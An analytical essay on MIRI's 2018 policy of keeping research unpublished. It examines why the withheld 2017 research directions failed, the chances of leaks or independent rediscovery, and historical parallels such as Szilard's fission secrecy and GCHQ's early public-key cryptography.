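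Writing for outsiders can also help the writer. Before the policy, the donor who had spent years talking with MIRI's researchers discussed clarity with a MIRI board member, who argued that researchers in a young field should not choose problems by how easy they will be to explain, because this discourages ambitious work. The donor agreed, but he thought that trying to explain an idea clearly was useful even for purely internal progress, because it often makes people realise that they don't understand something they thought they did. He suspected that MIRI put too little effort into this. Soares counted the time that privacy would save on exposition, but if the donor was right, some of that time had been advancing the research.

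A later critic complained that in some areas nobody knew what MIRI had tried, what had failed, or why. Outsiders must therefore either risk repeating the same mistakes or take MIRI's word that an approach is hopeless. The critic also thought people were reluctant to propose strange ideas because they assumed MIRI had probably tried them in private and not written up the failure. This could discourage work on ideas MIRI had never considered. The charity reviewer knew of an earlier case, in 2010, in which MIRI decided not to publish something for reasons similar to those behind the 2018 policy. As far as the reviewer knew, MIRI never released it. MIRI may since have forgotten it.

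When MIRI gave up its main work on the 2017 directions, it explained the failure only in general terms. Soares was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. These explanations have very different consequences for anyone considering a similar project, and outside researchers might have helped decide between them if they had seen the details. But Soares still had some hope for the theory, so he thought the reasons for keeping it private still applied.

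## What became of the research that was withheld?

In December 2019 Soares was disappointed with the pace of the 2017 research directions but still hopeful about them. A year later he had stopped pursuing them as his main project. MIRI later made policy and public communication its priorities, and it has never published a detailed account of what the withheld research found.

### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

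In its 2019 fundraising post, MIRI quoted Soares as saying that progress had been "slower than expected", though he had "a sense of steady progress" and felt a little less confused each week. He and his colleagues would typically puzzle over a difficulty for hours, then realise that they had been thinking about something wrongly. For example, they might notice that order theory, the mathematics of ranking things, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. Pieces of separate frameworks would turn out to be the same, and the frameworks would get simpler.

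He had expected exciting results sooner and was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusion. But he noted that sizeable results in this kind of research are often years apart, and he still expected some on the central obstacles to alignment "reasonably soon".

Soares's evidence of progress was mostly his feeling that he understood more. Deconfusion is supposed to produce that feeling, but so does working on an elegant theory that turns out to be useless. Soares could have told the two apart by using the new frameworks to solve an important alignment problem, but by his own account he was still waiting for such a result.

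In December 2020 he wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) was milder, reporting less concrete progress than expected and a decision to scale the work back.

Soares could not say whether MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flawed theory was to blame. He lost hope partly because the work was slow. He thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline, and that if a project was too slow they should switch to one with a real chance of shaping the first AGI systems. By that standard, the project could have failed even if its ideas were right, because a sound theory that takes thirty years to finish would come too late if AGI arrived in fifteen.

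MIRI had also changed how it worked that year, with many of its researchers living and working together in fairly rural places during the pandemic. MIRI reported that this shortened their feedback cycles and led them to run more experiments on the questions most likely to change their minds. They changed direction more often as a result, and MIRI called its move away from the 2017 directions the biggest such change. If that is right, some of the delay in giving up the project came from how colleagues had worked together, which MIRI could have changed without telling outsiders anything.

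Some of the staff on the project left because MIRI was moving away from work that particularly suited them. Others tried to rescue the research or moved to new experiments. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, and MIRI thought it might use some of the insights, in a different form, in later plans. MIRI was no more optimistic about anyone else's approach than before.

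MIRI spent about $19 million from 2017 to 2020. The 2017 research directions were its largest focus in the later part of that period, but the money also paid for its public research, its workshops and moving staff during the pandemic. MIRI did not publish a figure for the withheld work alone.

### The move to policy and communication

In 2021 and 2022, MIRI continued to support the 2017 research directions on a smaller scale, alongside agent foundations, while its leaders looked for a better plan. A staff member later wrote that the old directions might still offer a "tiny scrap of hope", but that MIRI knew of no approach that offered significant hope. Another employee mentioned a team, separate from agent foundations, that had worked continuously since 2017, but did not say what it worked on.

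In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, described the strategy MIRI had adopted the year before. Its first objective was an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people, and its second was to explain the danger to a wide audience. The third was research, which Bourgon expected to get less priority than the other two. He thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers could make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and wrote that they had not made much so far, "including at MIRI". He was more hopeful about politics than before because, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the public and officials had taken the risk more seriously than MIRI expected. A MIRI researcher dissented in a footnote, arguing that in the longer run research was still what MIRI did best.

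Bourgon also reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected. They now thought it more plausible that developers could build a catastrophically dangerous AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. If so, unpublished insights matter less, because developers do not need them. Soares had already accepted in 2018 that short timelines would remove most of the danger of publishing. But there is no sign that MIRI saw this as a reason to release its older work.

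MIRI may have been right not to publish the research. Bourgon reported a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023. Their median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years, and most expected it in under ten. One expected it to take 52 years, and the policy was meant to protect against that sort of long wait.

MIRI's agent foundations research, which it had mostly conducted in public, ended a few months later. MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team, but became increasingly pessimistic about it getting significant results in time because AI capabilities had advanced so quickly. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding and MIRI as its legal home, but decided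 that parting was best.

### Did secrecy contribute to the failure?

The end of agent foundations, MIRI's open programme, is evidence against blaming the failure of the closed 2017 research directions mainly on secrecy. Soares and Yudkowsky lost hope in both for much the same reason, that progress was too slow for the time they thought remained. The comparison is imperfect because the two programmes had different methods and partly different staff, and agent foundations ran for about ten years while the 2017 directions ran for four.

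Openness affected what survived. Anyone can still read and use logical induction or *Embedded Agency*. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he mainly expected to continue the same research, and he asked readers to fund it. Someone who left the 2017 project could not easily have done the same, because they would have been asking for money to continue work they could not describe.

Soares did not list secrecy among the possible causes, though it could count among the mistakes in how MIRI carried out the project. In 2018 he had predicted that the policy would speed research up considerably. The slow progress is some evidence against that prediction, but he could reply that working in the open would have been even slower. Demski's impression was that the policy slowed research down.

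The project's failure is very weak evidence about whether secrecy hurt it. Suppose that secrecy halved the chance of success, from 10% to 5%. Secrecy would then have been a terrible policy, but the project would have failed 90% of the time without it and 95% with it. Bourgon thought the rest of the field had not made much progress either, which suggests that everyone's chance of success was low.

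It would be more useful to know how particular mistakes happened, including how long the team pursued a bad idea and whether an outsider would have seen the problem in an afternoon. The late conversation between Kwa's team and Shlegeris is some evidence of this kind. But secrecy did not cause all of that team's mistakes, because confidentiality did not stop it from reading published research. Kwa told Bird Concept and colleagues that some of the team's work concerned symbolic reasoning, AI that runs on explicit logical rules. The team wrote code from scratch for a standard algorithm that checks whether a logical formula can be true, and read a few papers, but did not look much at neighbouring fields such as logic. Kwa had the impression that most earlier efforts of this kind had failed, and a year later he still did not know why.

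Nobody has published comparable details about the 2017 directions, and the people who could do so have a reason not to. In a written debate, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who disagreed with him about how AGI would develop, faced a dilemma about theories of AGI capabilities. If such a theory is true, stating it harms the world, and if it is false, nobody should base an argument on it. A full explanation of MIRI's failure would have the same problem. Soares was not confident that the theory was wrong, so he could not safely explain it.

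MIRI could still have reported how many people worked on the project, how many approaches it abandoned and how long each one lasted, without revealing the theory. Those facts would not have been enough to show whether secrecy did any harm, but they would have narrowed down Soares's three explanations.

### Results that MIRI released

MIRI has not published any result that it said came from its 2017 research directions. The closest is Soares's tiling-agents solution, which he found while working mainly on those directions, though it belongs to agent foundations. MIRI presented this as a sign that its lines of research were connected.

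In November 2018 MIRI said it expected to publish two larger papers, one by Soares on tiling agents and one on inner alignment. The inner alignment paper seems to have come out in 2019 as *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and MIRI was very happy with the discussion it started. Soares's paper is not among the write-ups that MIRI highlighted in 2019 or 2020. This does not mean that MIRI judged it dangerous, since a result can stay private for years simply because its author is busy.

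In 2024 Demski still described tiling agents as his main research programme. He wanted to know when an AI that can modify itself will preserve the properties that make it safe, and when people can justifiably trust an AI. He thought the main difficulty was trusting something at least as intelligent as oneself without being able to predict its behaviour in detail. MIRI's private result, whatever it was, had therefore not settled the subject for Demski, who had been at MIRI with Soares for years. This doesn't imply that Soares's solution was wrong, because Demski's questions are broader than the original problem.

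Soares and Yudkowsky shared much more of their general outlook after 2020. They debated other researchers at length in writing, and Soares published posts on the "sharp left turn" and on what he called deep deceptiveness. These posts explain why he expects attempts at alignment to fail, but they don't present the alternative to gradient descent that MIRI had been trying to build.

### Leaks

There seems to be no public report that any of MIRI's withheld research leaked. This is only weak evidence that none did. Outsiders do not know what MIRI was withholding, so they would not recognise a leaked idea as MIRI's. MIRI's staff would recognise it, but reporting the leak would draw attention to the idea.

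If most leaks would go unreported, the lack of any reported leak is only weak evidence that none happened. For example, if the probability of a leak was 50% to begin with and the public would hear about one leak in twenty, hearing nothing should lower that probability only to about 49%. These figures are invented for illustration.

A very successful leak would be easier to notice. MIRI was looking for a method as general as gradient descent, and the leading AI systems still learn by gradient descent, so a competitor probably did not obtain a working replacement and put it to wide use. But MIRI did not have a working replacement, and the worry in 2018 was that partial ideas would help other researchers in unforeseeable ways. If that happened, the only trace would probably be a paper that cites other sources, or a training method that a company keeps to itself.

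### Rediscovery

The closest documented case of outsiders reaching the same ideas comes from Kwa. He joined MIRI in 2022 partly because he thought the rest of the field might be neglecting ways for alignment to fail that Soares understood. He then found that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, was already thinking about them. His two examples were the problem of translating between the concepts an AI uses internally and the ones people use, and the possibility that a trained system contains a search process of its own.

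These ideas are about alignment, so if ARC and MIRI both work on them, some effort may be wasted, but the work doesn't produce more powerful AI. The case therefore does not show that capabilities researchers would have found the insights MIRI most wanted to keep from them. MIRI also wasn't hiding these particular problems, since Soares wrote about them publicly. Kwa had mistakenly thought others were neglecting them.

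ARC's research was also unusually likely to overlap with MIRI's. Christiano was one of the few outsiders who had engaged seriously with MIRI's published research, so ARC was already familiar with the subject. In terms of the earlier worked example, ARC would have a much higher *r* than a typical AI company.

Kwa reported another overlap that has more to do with the leak his team feared, the spread of Soares's way of thinking. He described a large part of the method, in which a researcher starts with two conflicting intuitions, one suggesting that something is possible and the other that it is impossible, then works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the conflict goes away.

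Kwa learned from the researcher Lawrence Chan that the Center for Human-Compatible AI, UC Berkeley's alignment group, had done something similar when it studied how to infer what people want from what they do. Theorems suggest that this is impossible, because many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour. Yet people can usually guess what someone wants by watching them perform a task. So the Berkeley group was using at least the outline of the method, without any leak from Kwa's team. It resolved its confusion fairly quickly and moved on to theorems and experiments, which Kwa's team never managed. Kwa guessed that the Berkeley group's problem was simpler.

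However, the way of thinking may be harder to copy than the outline. Kwa never learned how Soares came up with productive pairs of intuitions. When his teammates tried to share theirs, he found them either dumb or inscrutable. If a year of mentoring did not pass on this skill, a conversation with a friend at OpenAI probably would not have either. This is reassuring only about the way of thinking, since ideas and results can spread more easily than skills.

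Gillen described how the team's work led unintentionally back to older MIRI research. He began with a simple model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing the meaning of its goal. Barnett pointed out that this agent could not plan to gather evidence. When they tried to fix that, the agent had to predict its own future planning, which raised problems that had motivated logical induction and MIRI's earlier research on how an agent can reason about a smarter successor. This suggests that people who start from the same questions tend to meet the same obstacles, which would make rediscovery more likely. But the team had Soares as its mentor and knew MIRI's papers, so its experience is weak evidence about outsiders who have neither.

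### How much did fear of capabilities account for?

In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a reader assumed that MIRI had kept most of its work from the public for fear of infohazards (true information that could cause harm if it spread) and asked for a list of its outputs and budgets. For projects too dangerous to describe, the reader suggested that MIRI could still give each one's type, the hours spent on it, whether it was still running, and any effect it had had.

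The MIRI employee who traced the policy to fear of speeding up AI answered that the reader might be slightly overestimating how much MIRI had withheld for that reason. The employee said MIRI published no complete list of outputs, for example, because it wanted the freedom to try many odd projects, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one. MIRI was asking for money from donors who were willing to accept that, and the employee thought other donors should give it less.

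This reply does not show how much dangerous material MIRI holds. It does suggest that outsiders should not assume everything unpublished is dangerous, since some of it probably stayed private because nobody thought it worth writing up. Similarly, a member of MIRI's communications staff said that MIRI had not been good at communicating its research partly because of deliberate secrecy and partly because communicating is hard.

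When asked which projects had succeeded, the employee stressed that the answer was a personal opinion. They called agent foundations a "slam dunk" for its time because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency among AI researchers. They also thought that a research push in 2020 and 2021, an ambitious project in which many people worked on a speculative idea, had been the right bet, though it had "resulted in (essentially) nothing".

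Those dates do not match the 2017 directions, which Soares stopped focusing on in 2020. The employee may have misdated that project or meant a later one. If it was a separate project, MIRI made two large attempts at something new within about five years, and outsiders know even less about the later one.

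## Do other cases show that a small group can keep an insight to itself?

Older secrets are easier to judge than MIRI's because the people who kept them eventually explained themselves and historians have read their letters. MIRI had studied one such case. In 2015, three years before it announced its own policy, it published Katja Grace's history of the physicist Leo Szilard and the danger of nuclear weapons, partly to look for lessons about highly advanced AI (*New report*, 2015).

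A few cases are not enough to estimate the rates in the worked example, and each differs from MIRI's in important ways. Toby Ord (2022), an Oxford researcher, suggested reading the history of the atomic bomb as another traveller's account of a nearby land rather than as a map.

### Szilard and the fission papers

Szilard was a Hungarian refugee living in England when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, could make an atom release two more neutrons, those could make two more atoms release four, and so on. Such a reaction might power industry or a bomb, but Szilard knew of no atom that behaved this way. He patented the idea anyway and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret.

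Historians disagree about what Szilard wanted from the patent. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) treats it as an attempt to control how others used the idea. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace that Szilard was trying to interest the authorities in funding research (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*). MIRI concluded that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor got the military's attention.

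In 1935 Szilard proposed that laboratories in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share their dangerous results only with each other. Britain's leading physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the versions he had in mind, and secrecy in science was alien to them.

In January 1939, Szilard learned in New York that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them, a process called fission. The chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough new neutrons. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought this unlikely and answered "Nuts!" when Szilard asked him to keep fission research secret.

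On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot on another matter. He mentioned that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but did not bring up secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed Szilard had dropped the plan. In March they published the news that fission releases neutrons.

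Both groups believed scientists everywhere were racing towards this result. According to Weart, only these two were doing this kind of experiment, yet they got the same answer within weeks of each other. One outside group was enough to reach the result independently, because both knew from the discovery of fission what to measure next.

The Columbia physicists had also sent papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to hold them back, and he reluctantly accepted the majority's wish. On 31 March Szilard's side cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed to help,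 and so did Niels Bohr, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

Joliot refused in early April. Weart gives several reasons:

- He believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy.
- His group thought a bomb was many years away, and that nuclear power for industry was much closer. They needed to be first with discoveries to raise money for it.
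- They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia.
- They expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.
- They had probably seen an American news release that wrongly credited a group in Washington with having already made their discovery.

The US government's official history, Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes the refusal more simply to a letter that reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

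On 22 April the journal *Nature* printed the French group's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research, and something similar may have happened in the Soviet Union. Weart thinks Szilard's plan came "within an inch of success".

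Szilard's task was harder than MIRI's in that he needed competitors in several countries to withhold a number each of them could measure, and a single refusal ruined the plan. MIRI needed only its own staff to agree. But because war was close, Szilard's secret would have been worth keeping for even a few years, while MIRI wanted to guard against an AGI that might be decades away.

### What the physicists managed to withhold

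Self-censorship worked better the following year. Szilard began with his own calculations for a nuclear reactor, which he sent to the *Physical Review* in February 1940 with a request not to print them yet. The journal's editor acknowledged the paper in a letter that gives its title (Tate, 1940). Even the title would have been a useful hint, because it refers to a chain reaction in systems composed of uranium and carbon.

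Carbon mattered because a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs almost none. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, then asked Fermi to keep it secret, and he did. Later that year German physicists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it.

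Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI was more cautious, concluding that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation but may not have made much difference, because the project was far behind for unrelated reasons.

The carbon result is the best example here of a small group keeping a valuable secret for years. It stayed secret partly through luck, because the Germans had looked into the right question but got the wrong answer. The secrecy may also have misled America's future allies. Joliot's collaborators had settled on deuterium too, and when they escaped to England, the British followed their lead. The security practitioner who criticised MIRI's policy in 2019 warned of this kind of harm to friends.

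Other episodes support Soares's claim that researchers often cannot see where an idea leads. In May 1940 Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, wrote a paper suggesting that a reactor would turn the common form of uranium into a new element that would itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which was used in the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. According to Weart, Turner had not realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb. He withheld the paper at Szilard's request.

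A few weeks later Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, published their observation of the first step in the same process, which they had not connected with fission. Kwa's suggestion that a group should go private once its results become impressive would not have prevented either paper's publication, because the physicists who wrote them did not see what was impressive about their results.

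Protests at the Berkeley paper from scientists as far away as Britain helped to settle the argument about secrecy. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee released the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers. Breit said he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates, so that nobody would lose credit. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American scientists published on fission, although the government had taken no part. APS News (2024) describes the *Physical Review*'s correspondence from the 1940s, in which three leading physicists debated when to print the secret research.

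The physicists' attitudes had changed because France was falling to Germany. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier. Few AI researchers in 2018 felt they faced a comparable emergency, so MIRI could not have organised a similar scheme across the field, and its policy covered only its own work.

Wellerstein considers this system Szilard's most important contribution. It gradually became the secrecy regime of the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb. The people who set it up had expected it to be temporary, but it outlasted the war. Perhaps MIRI should have learned more from this, since its own policy had no end date either.

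### How the silence gave the secret away

An attentive reader can also learn something from censorship. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new papers on nuclear physics, and rightly concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union start its own, according to The New York Review of Books, which draws on the work of the historian David Holloway. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, so the gap in the journals may have had little practical effect.

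MIRI's policy was better for keeping insights secret than a narrower one would have been. If a group publishes its harmless results and hides the dangerous ones, outsiders can tell from the gaps where to look. MIRI withheld most things by default, so its silence on a subject was very weak evidence of whether it had found anything there, and outsiders could learn more from the 2018 announcement.

After World War II, a group of Manhattan Project scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept", according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. They thought Soviet physicists could discover the same facts about nature, and that secrecy could at best slow them slightly. In September 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had played a leading role in starting the project, told President Truman that the country could not keep science from the Russians without also keeping it from most American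 scientists. These arguments were strong in 1945 because two bombs had just shown that atomic weapons were possible. MIRI had shown nobody that its approach would work, so outsiders had much less reason to try it.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

The invention of public-key cryptography is closer to MIRI's case, because it began with an idea that seemed impossible. James Ellis worked at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. In the 1960s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Governments and banks sent keys by courier, which was expensive and risky, but nearly everyone believed that sharing a key in advance was unavoidable.

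In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalled that he changed his mind about whether secure messages required a shared secret after reading a 1944 report from the telephone company Bell. Its author proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and then subtract it at their own end. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, and the caller and receiver would not need to share a secret. Ellis saw that secure messages might be possible if the recipient took part in the scrambling. One night in bed he asked himself whether this could work with ordinary coded messages, and within minutes he proved that it could in principle.

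Ellis wrote up the proof in January 1970 but could not find a practical method. His colleagues, some of whom thought the idea was crazy, had not found one by late 1973, when a recruit named Clifford Cocks heard about the problem. Cocks said in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that he hadn't realised how many people had tried and failed. He worked out the basis of a method at home that evening. He had studied number theory, so he thought of multiplying prime numbers, which is easy to do and hard to undo.

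Cocks (1973) set out the method for his colleagues in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, and it works even with tiny numbers. Suppose the recipient picks the primes 3 and 5 and announces their product, 15. To send the number 7, the sender multiplies fifteen sevens together, divides by 15 and sends the remainder, which is 13. The recipient cubes 13 and divides by 5, which leaves 2, then divides 13 by 3, which leaves 1. The only number below 15 with those two remainders is 7. An eavesdropper who can split 15 into 3 and 5 can do the same. Splitting 15 is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to split the product of two large enough primes.

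Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson found a different method soon afterwards, which Williamson (1974), in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, described. He later devised a simpler one that lets two people agree on a key in public. American academics reached all the main ideas without knowing about GCHQ's work, as the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie* confirms. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the general idea and the method for agreeing on a key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, found a slightly more general form of Cocks's method, which people now call RSA. Ellis's references give the dates:

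| Idea | Written up at GCHQ | Written up by academics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure messages without a shared key are possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | about 6 years 5 months |
| A method that uses the product of two primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | about 3 years 4 months |
| A method for agreeing on a key in public | August 1976 | November 1976 | about 3 months |

The last gap understates GCHQ's lead, because Williamson had thought of his method long before he wrote it up.

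GCHQ protected the secret much better than MIRI could have hoped to. It told allied intelligence agencies, and Cocks remembers that rumours circulated for years and that academics asked him about them, but there is no sign that a leak helped the Americans. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepts that the two sides invented the idea in parallel. In the worked example's terms, GCHQ had cut the rate of leaks to nearly zero, and other people found the idea anyway.

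If one outside group had been able to find Ellis's idea at a rate of 5% a year, the chance of a rediscovery within the six years and five months it took would have been about 27%. So the gap is compatible with a fairly low rate and some bad luck for GCHQ. The rediscovery would be less surprising if the rate was rising, which seems likely. Although Ellis's solution was a surprise, the problem it solved was public. Singh, in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, writes that the problem of distributing keys grew as communication networks did, and that everyone who used secret codes wanted a way around it.

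The later steps took less time in public research than at GCHQ. Cocks found his method nearly four years after Ellis's proof, while the MIT group found theirs about ten months after Diffie and Hellman first published the general idea. The comparison is imperfect, because Cocks needed only an evening once someone had explained the problem to him in the right way. But it suggests that GCHQ lost time by not putting the question to more mathematicians. Soares expected privacy to speed MIRI up, but if the next step needs a particular kind of person, as it did after Ellis's proof, a closed group may wait years for one to join.

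GCHQ also gained little from its head start. It decided, correctly in Cocks's view, that the method needed too much computing power for the machines of the time. By August 1976 Williamson had "come to doubt the whole theory", as he told colleagues in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, because he had no proof that his method was secure. The academics had no such proof either, but outsiders could attack their methods and propose improvements. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, says that GCHQ never thought of digital signatures, which let a reader check who wrote a message. He also says that GCHQ did not see non-secret encryption as a way to manage keys, but Ellis's account contradicts this, since it starts with the difficulty of managing keys.

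Cocks told Chalkdust that he had no idea how significant his work would become, because few people outside governments then used cryptography. Soares worried about this sort of unforeseeable use in 2018. Cocks learned about RSA by chance, from an article in *Scientific American* that he read over lunch. The case is also a warning about long delays, since the secret had lost most of its value by 1977 but GCHQ did not reveal it until December 1997. It had planned to do so in 1987 but became more cautious after a retired intelligence officer published embarrassing memoirs. Ellis died a month before the announcement. According to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*, he told Diffie only "you did more with it than we did" when they met in 1982, which was close to an admission.

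GCHQ lost some credit and a possible advantage over other countries when the Americans caught up, but MIRI thought that a rediscovery of its ideas could help bring about a catastrophe. MIRI's problem was also less familiar. Banks and armies knew that distributing keys was a nuisance, whereas most AI researchers in 2018 were happy with gradient descent and not looking for a replacement. That should have made others slower to rediscover MIRI's ideas, though Ellis also remembered that people had no incentive to look for something "so clearly impossible".

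### How often do people make the same discovery?

Szilard and Ellis are famous partly because other people found the same things, so their cases may give a misleading impression of how often this happens. The best-known general answer from sociology is Robert Merton's, in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961). He called discoveries that several people make independently "multiples", and argued that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, only the discoveries made by one person need a special explanation.

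Merton argued that scientists worry a great deal about being first, which suggests that they expect someone else to get there soon. As the historian John Hedley Brooke puts the argument, a discovery with only one author is one that others would have made independently if the author had not got there first. There were also long lists of multiple discoveries. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, cites a 1922 list of about 150 by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas. He also noted that people had periodically rediscovered the theory of multiple discovery itself.

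A list of examples has the same fault as Soares's history of small communities, which is that it leaves out the cases that went the other way. Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews researchers' attempts to count multiples among all the discoveries in a field:

- In 1966 Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians and scientists whether anyone had beaten them to a result. Most said it had happened at some point, and 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If those projects were on average half finished, the chance over a whole project is about 2.5%.
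- Structural biologists usually deposit their models of proteins in a shared database before publication. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these records to see when separate teams had been working on the same protein, which happened for 2.9% of proteins.
- Another team looked for important new technical words in papers on evolutionary medicine. More than one paper introduced the word in the same year in 5.6% of cases, but Clancy thinks this is too high, since one author may have written several of the papers.
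- Until 2013 the US patent office held a special procedure when two applicants claimed the same invention. It reached 1,329 such decisions between 1998 and 2014, or roughly one for every 5,000 successful applications.

Clancy then asks how long it would take someone else to find an idea if its discoverer dropped it. He considers a project that takes a year and carries a 2–3% risk that someone else will publish first. If that risk stays the same every year, the chance that nobody will publish the idea within 20 years is 54–67%. If the project takes two years and carries the same total risk, the chance is 74–82%.

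These figures support MIRI's policy much more than the worked example did. With a 2–3% yearly risk from all outsiders combined, a secret that nobody leaked would last 33 to 50 years on average. If each of 20 insiders also had a 1% yearly risk of leaking it, the average would fall to about four and a half years, and about nine in ten secrets would end through a leak. For an ordinary idea, then, MIRI's own staff would have been a greater risk to secrecy than its rivals.

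But MIRI's policy mattered most for exceptional ideas. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and much less common for the rest. A general alternative to gradient descent would certainly have been big, but only a few people thought it worth looking for. Whether MIRI could have kept one to itself therefore depends on what outsiders were paying attention to. Merton likewise thought discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are looking at the problem. In 2018 few investigators were looking at MIRI's problem, but MIRI had spent much of its history trying to attract more.

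Clancy also looks at periods when politics cut scientists off from each other. During the First World War, scientists on each side cited the other side's papers far less, and the two sides' research topics drifted apart. During the Cold War, which lasted longer, the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov's school developed whole areas in which Americans did much less work than the size of their profession would suggest. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when the Soviet Union opened up and he found that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems.

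This case is probably the best historical support for MIRI's assumption that others would not soon find its ideas. MIRI did foundational mathematics of a kind that a large, talented community can evidently miss for decades. But the Iron Curtain separated two communities with their own teachers and traditions, while MIRI's researchers had trained in the same places as other researchers and were following the same deep-learning boom.

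### GPT-2 and the open models

AI companies have found that a result doesn't stay private for long once they demonstrate it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes text, and at first held back the full version for fear of misuse. Outsiders reproduced it before the end of the year. OpenAI had already disclosed the model's abilities, size and general training method. It mainly withheld the numbers inside the trained model, which anyone with enough computing power could produce again. MIRI, by contrast, withheld its ideas and had no working system to show.

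Companies have since become more secretive about their methods, but rivals still catch up quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. In the worked example, a secret would last four months on average if nobody leaked it and sixty outside groups could each find it at a rate of 5% a year. The performance gap, however, measures how long a company's lead lasts, which may be longer or shorter than the life of any one idea. Competitors may find the same methods, hire people who know them, learn from the closed model's answers or get equally good results in some other way, and the gap doesn't show which of these happened.

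When a company sells access to a model, its competitors learn that the result is possible, how good it is and that customers will pay for it. MIRI had said publicly that it hoped to find something, and most of the field was not interested. An idea can stay private for a long time under those conditions. But if anyone had used one of MIRI's ideas to build a better system, other companies would have had a strong reason to match it within months.

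## How have other researchers and AI developers judged this kind of secrecy?

People in AI were arguing about openness before MIRI announced its policy. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement both within the AI safety community and outside it, and noted that many people feared concentrating the power to create AGI. Few of those who have joined the debate since then want researchers to publish everything or nothing. They disagree about which kinds of information are dangerous:

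- Soares has encouraged researchers to keep insights that could make AI much more powerful within a network of people who promise not to use them for that purpose. One LessWrong writer went further and proposed that nearly all ideas about AI should stay in private conversations between trusted alignment researchers.
- Anthropic, an AI company, has said that it considers no area of research automatically safe to publish, and that it weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI.
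- Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, favoured openness about safety methods and goals, but worried about openness about algorithms and code.
- Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, wanted people to share what they learn about the abilities of existing AI systems, even if this attracts investment.
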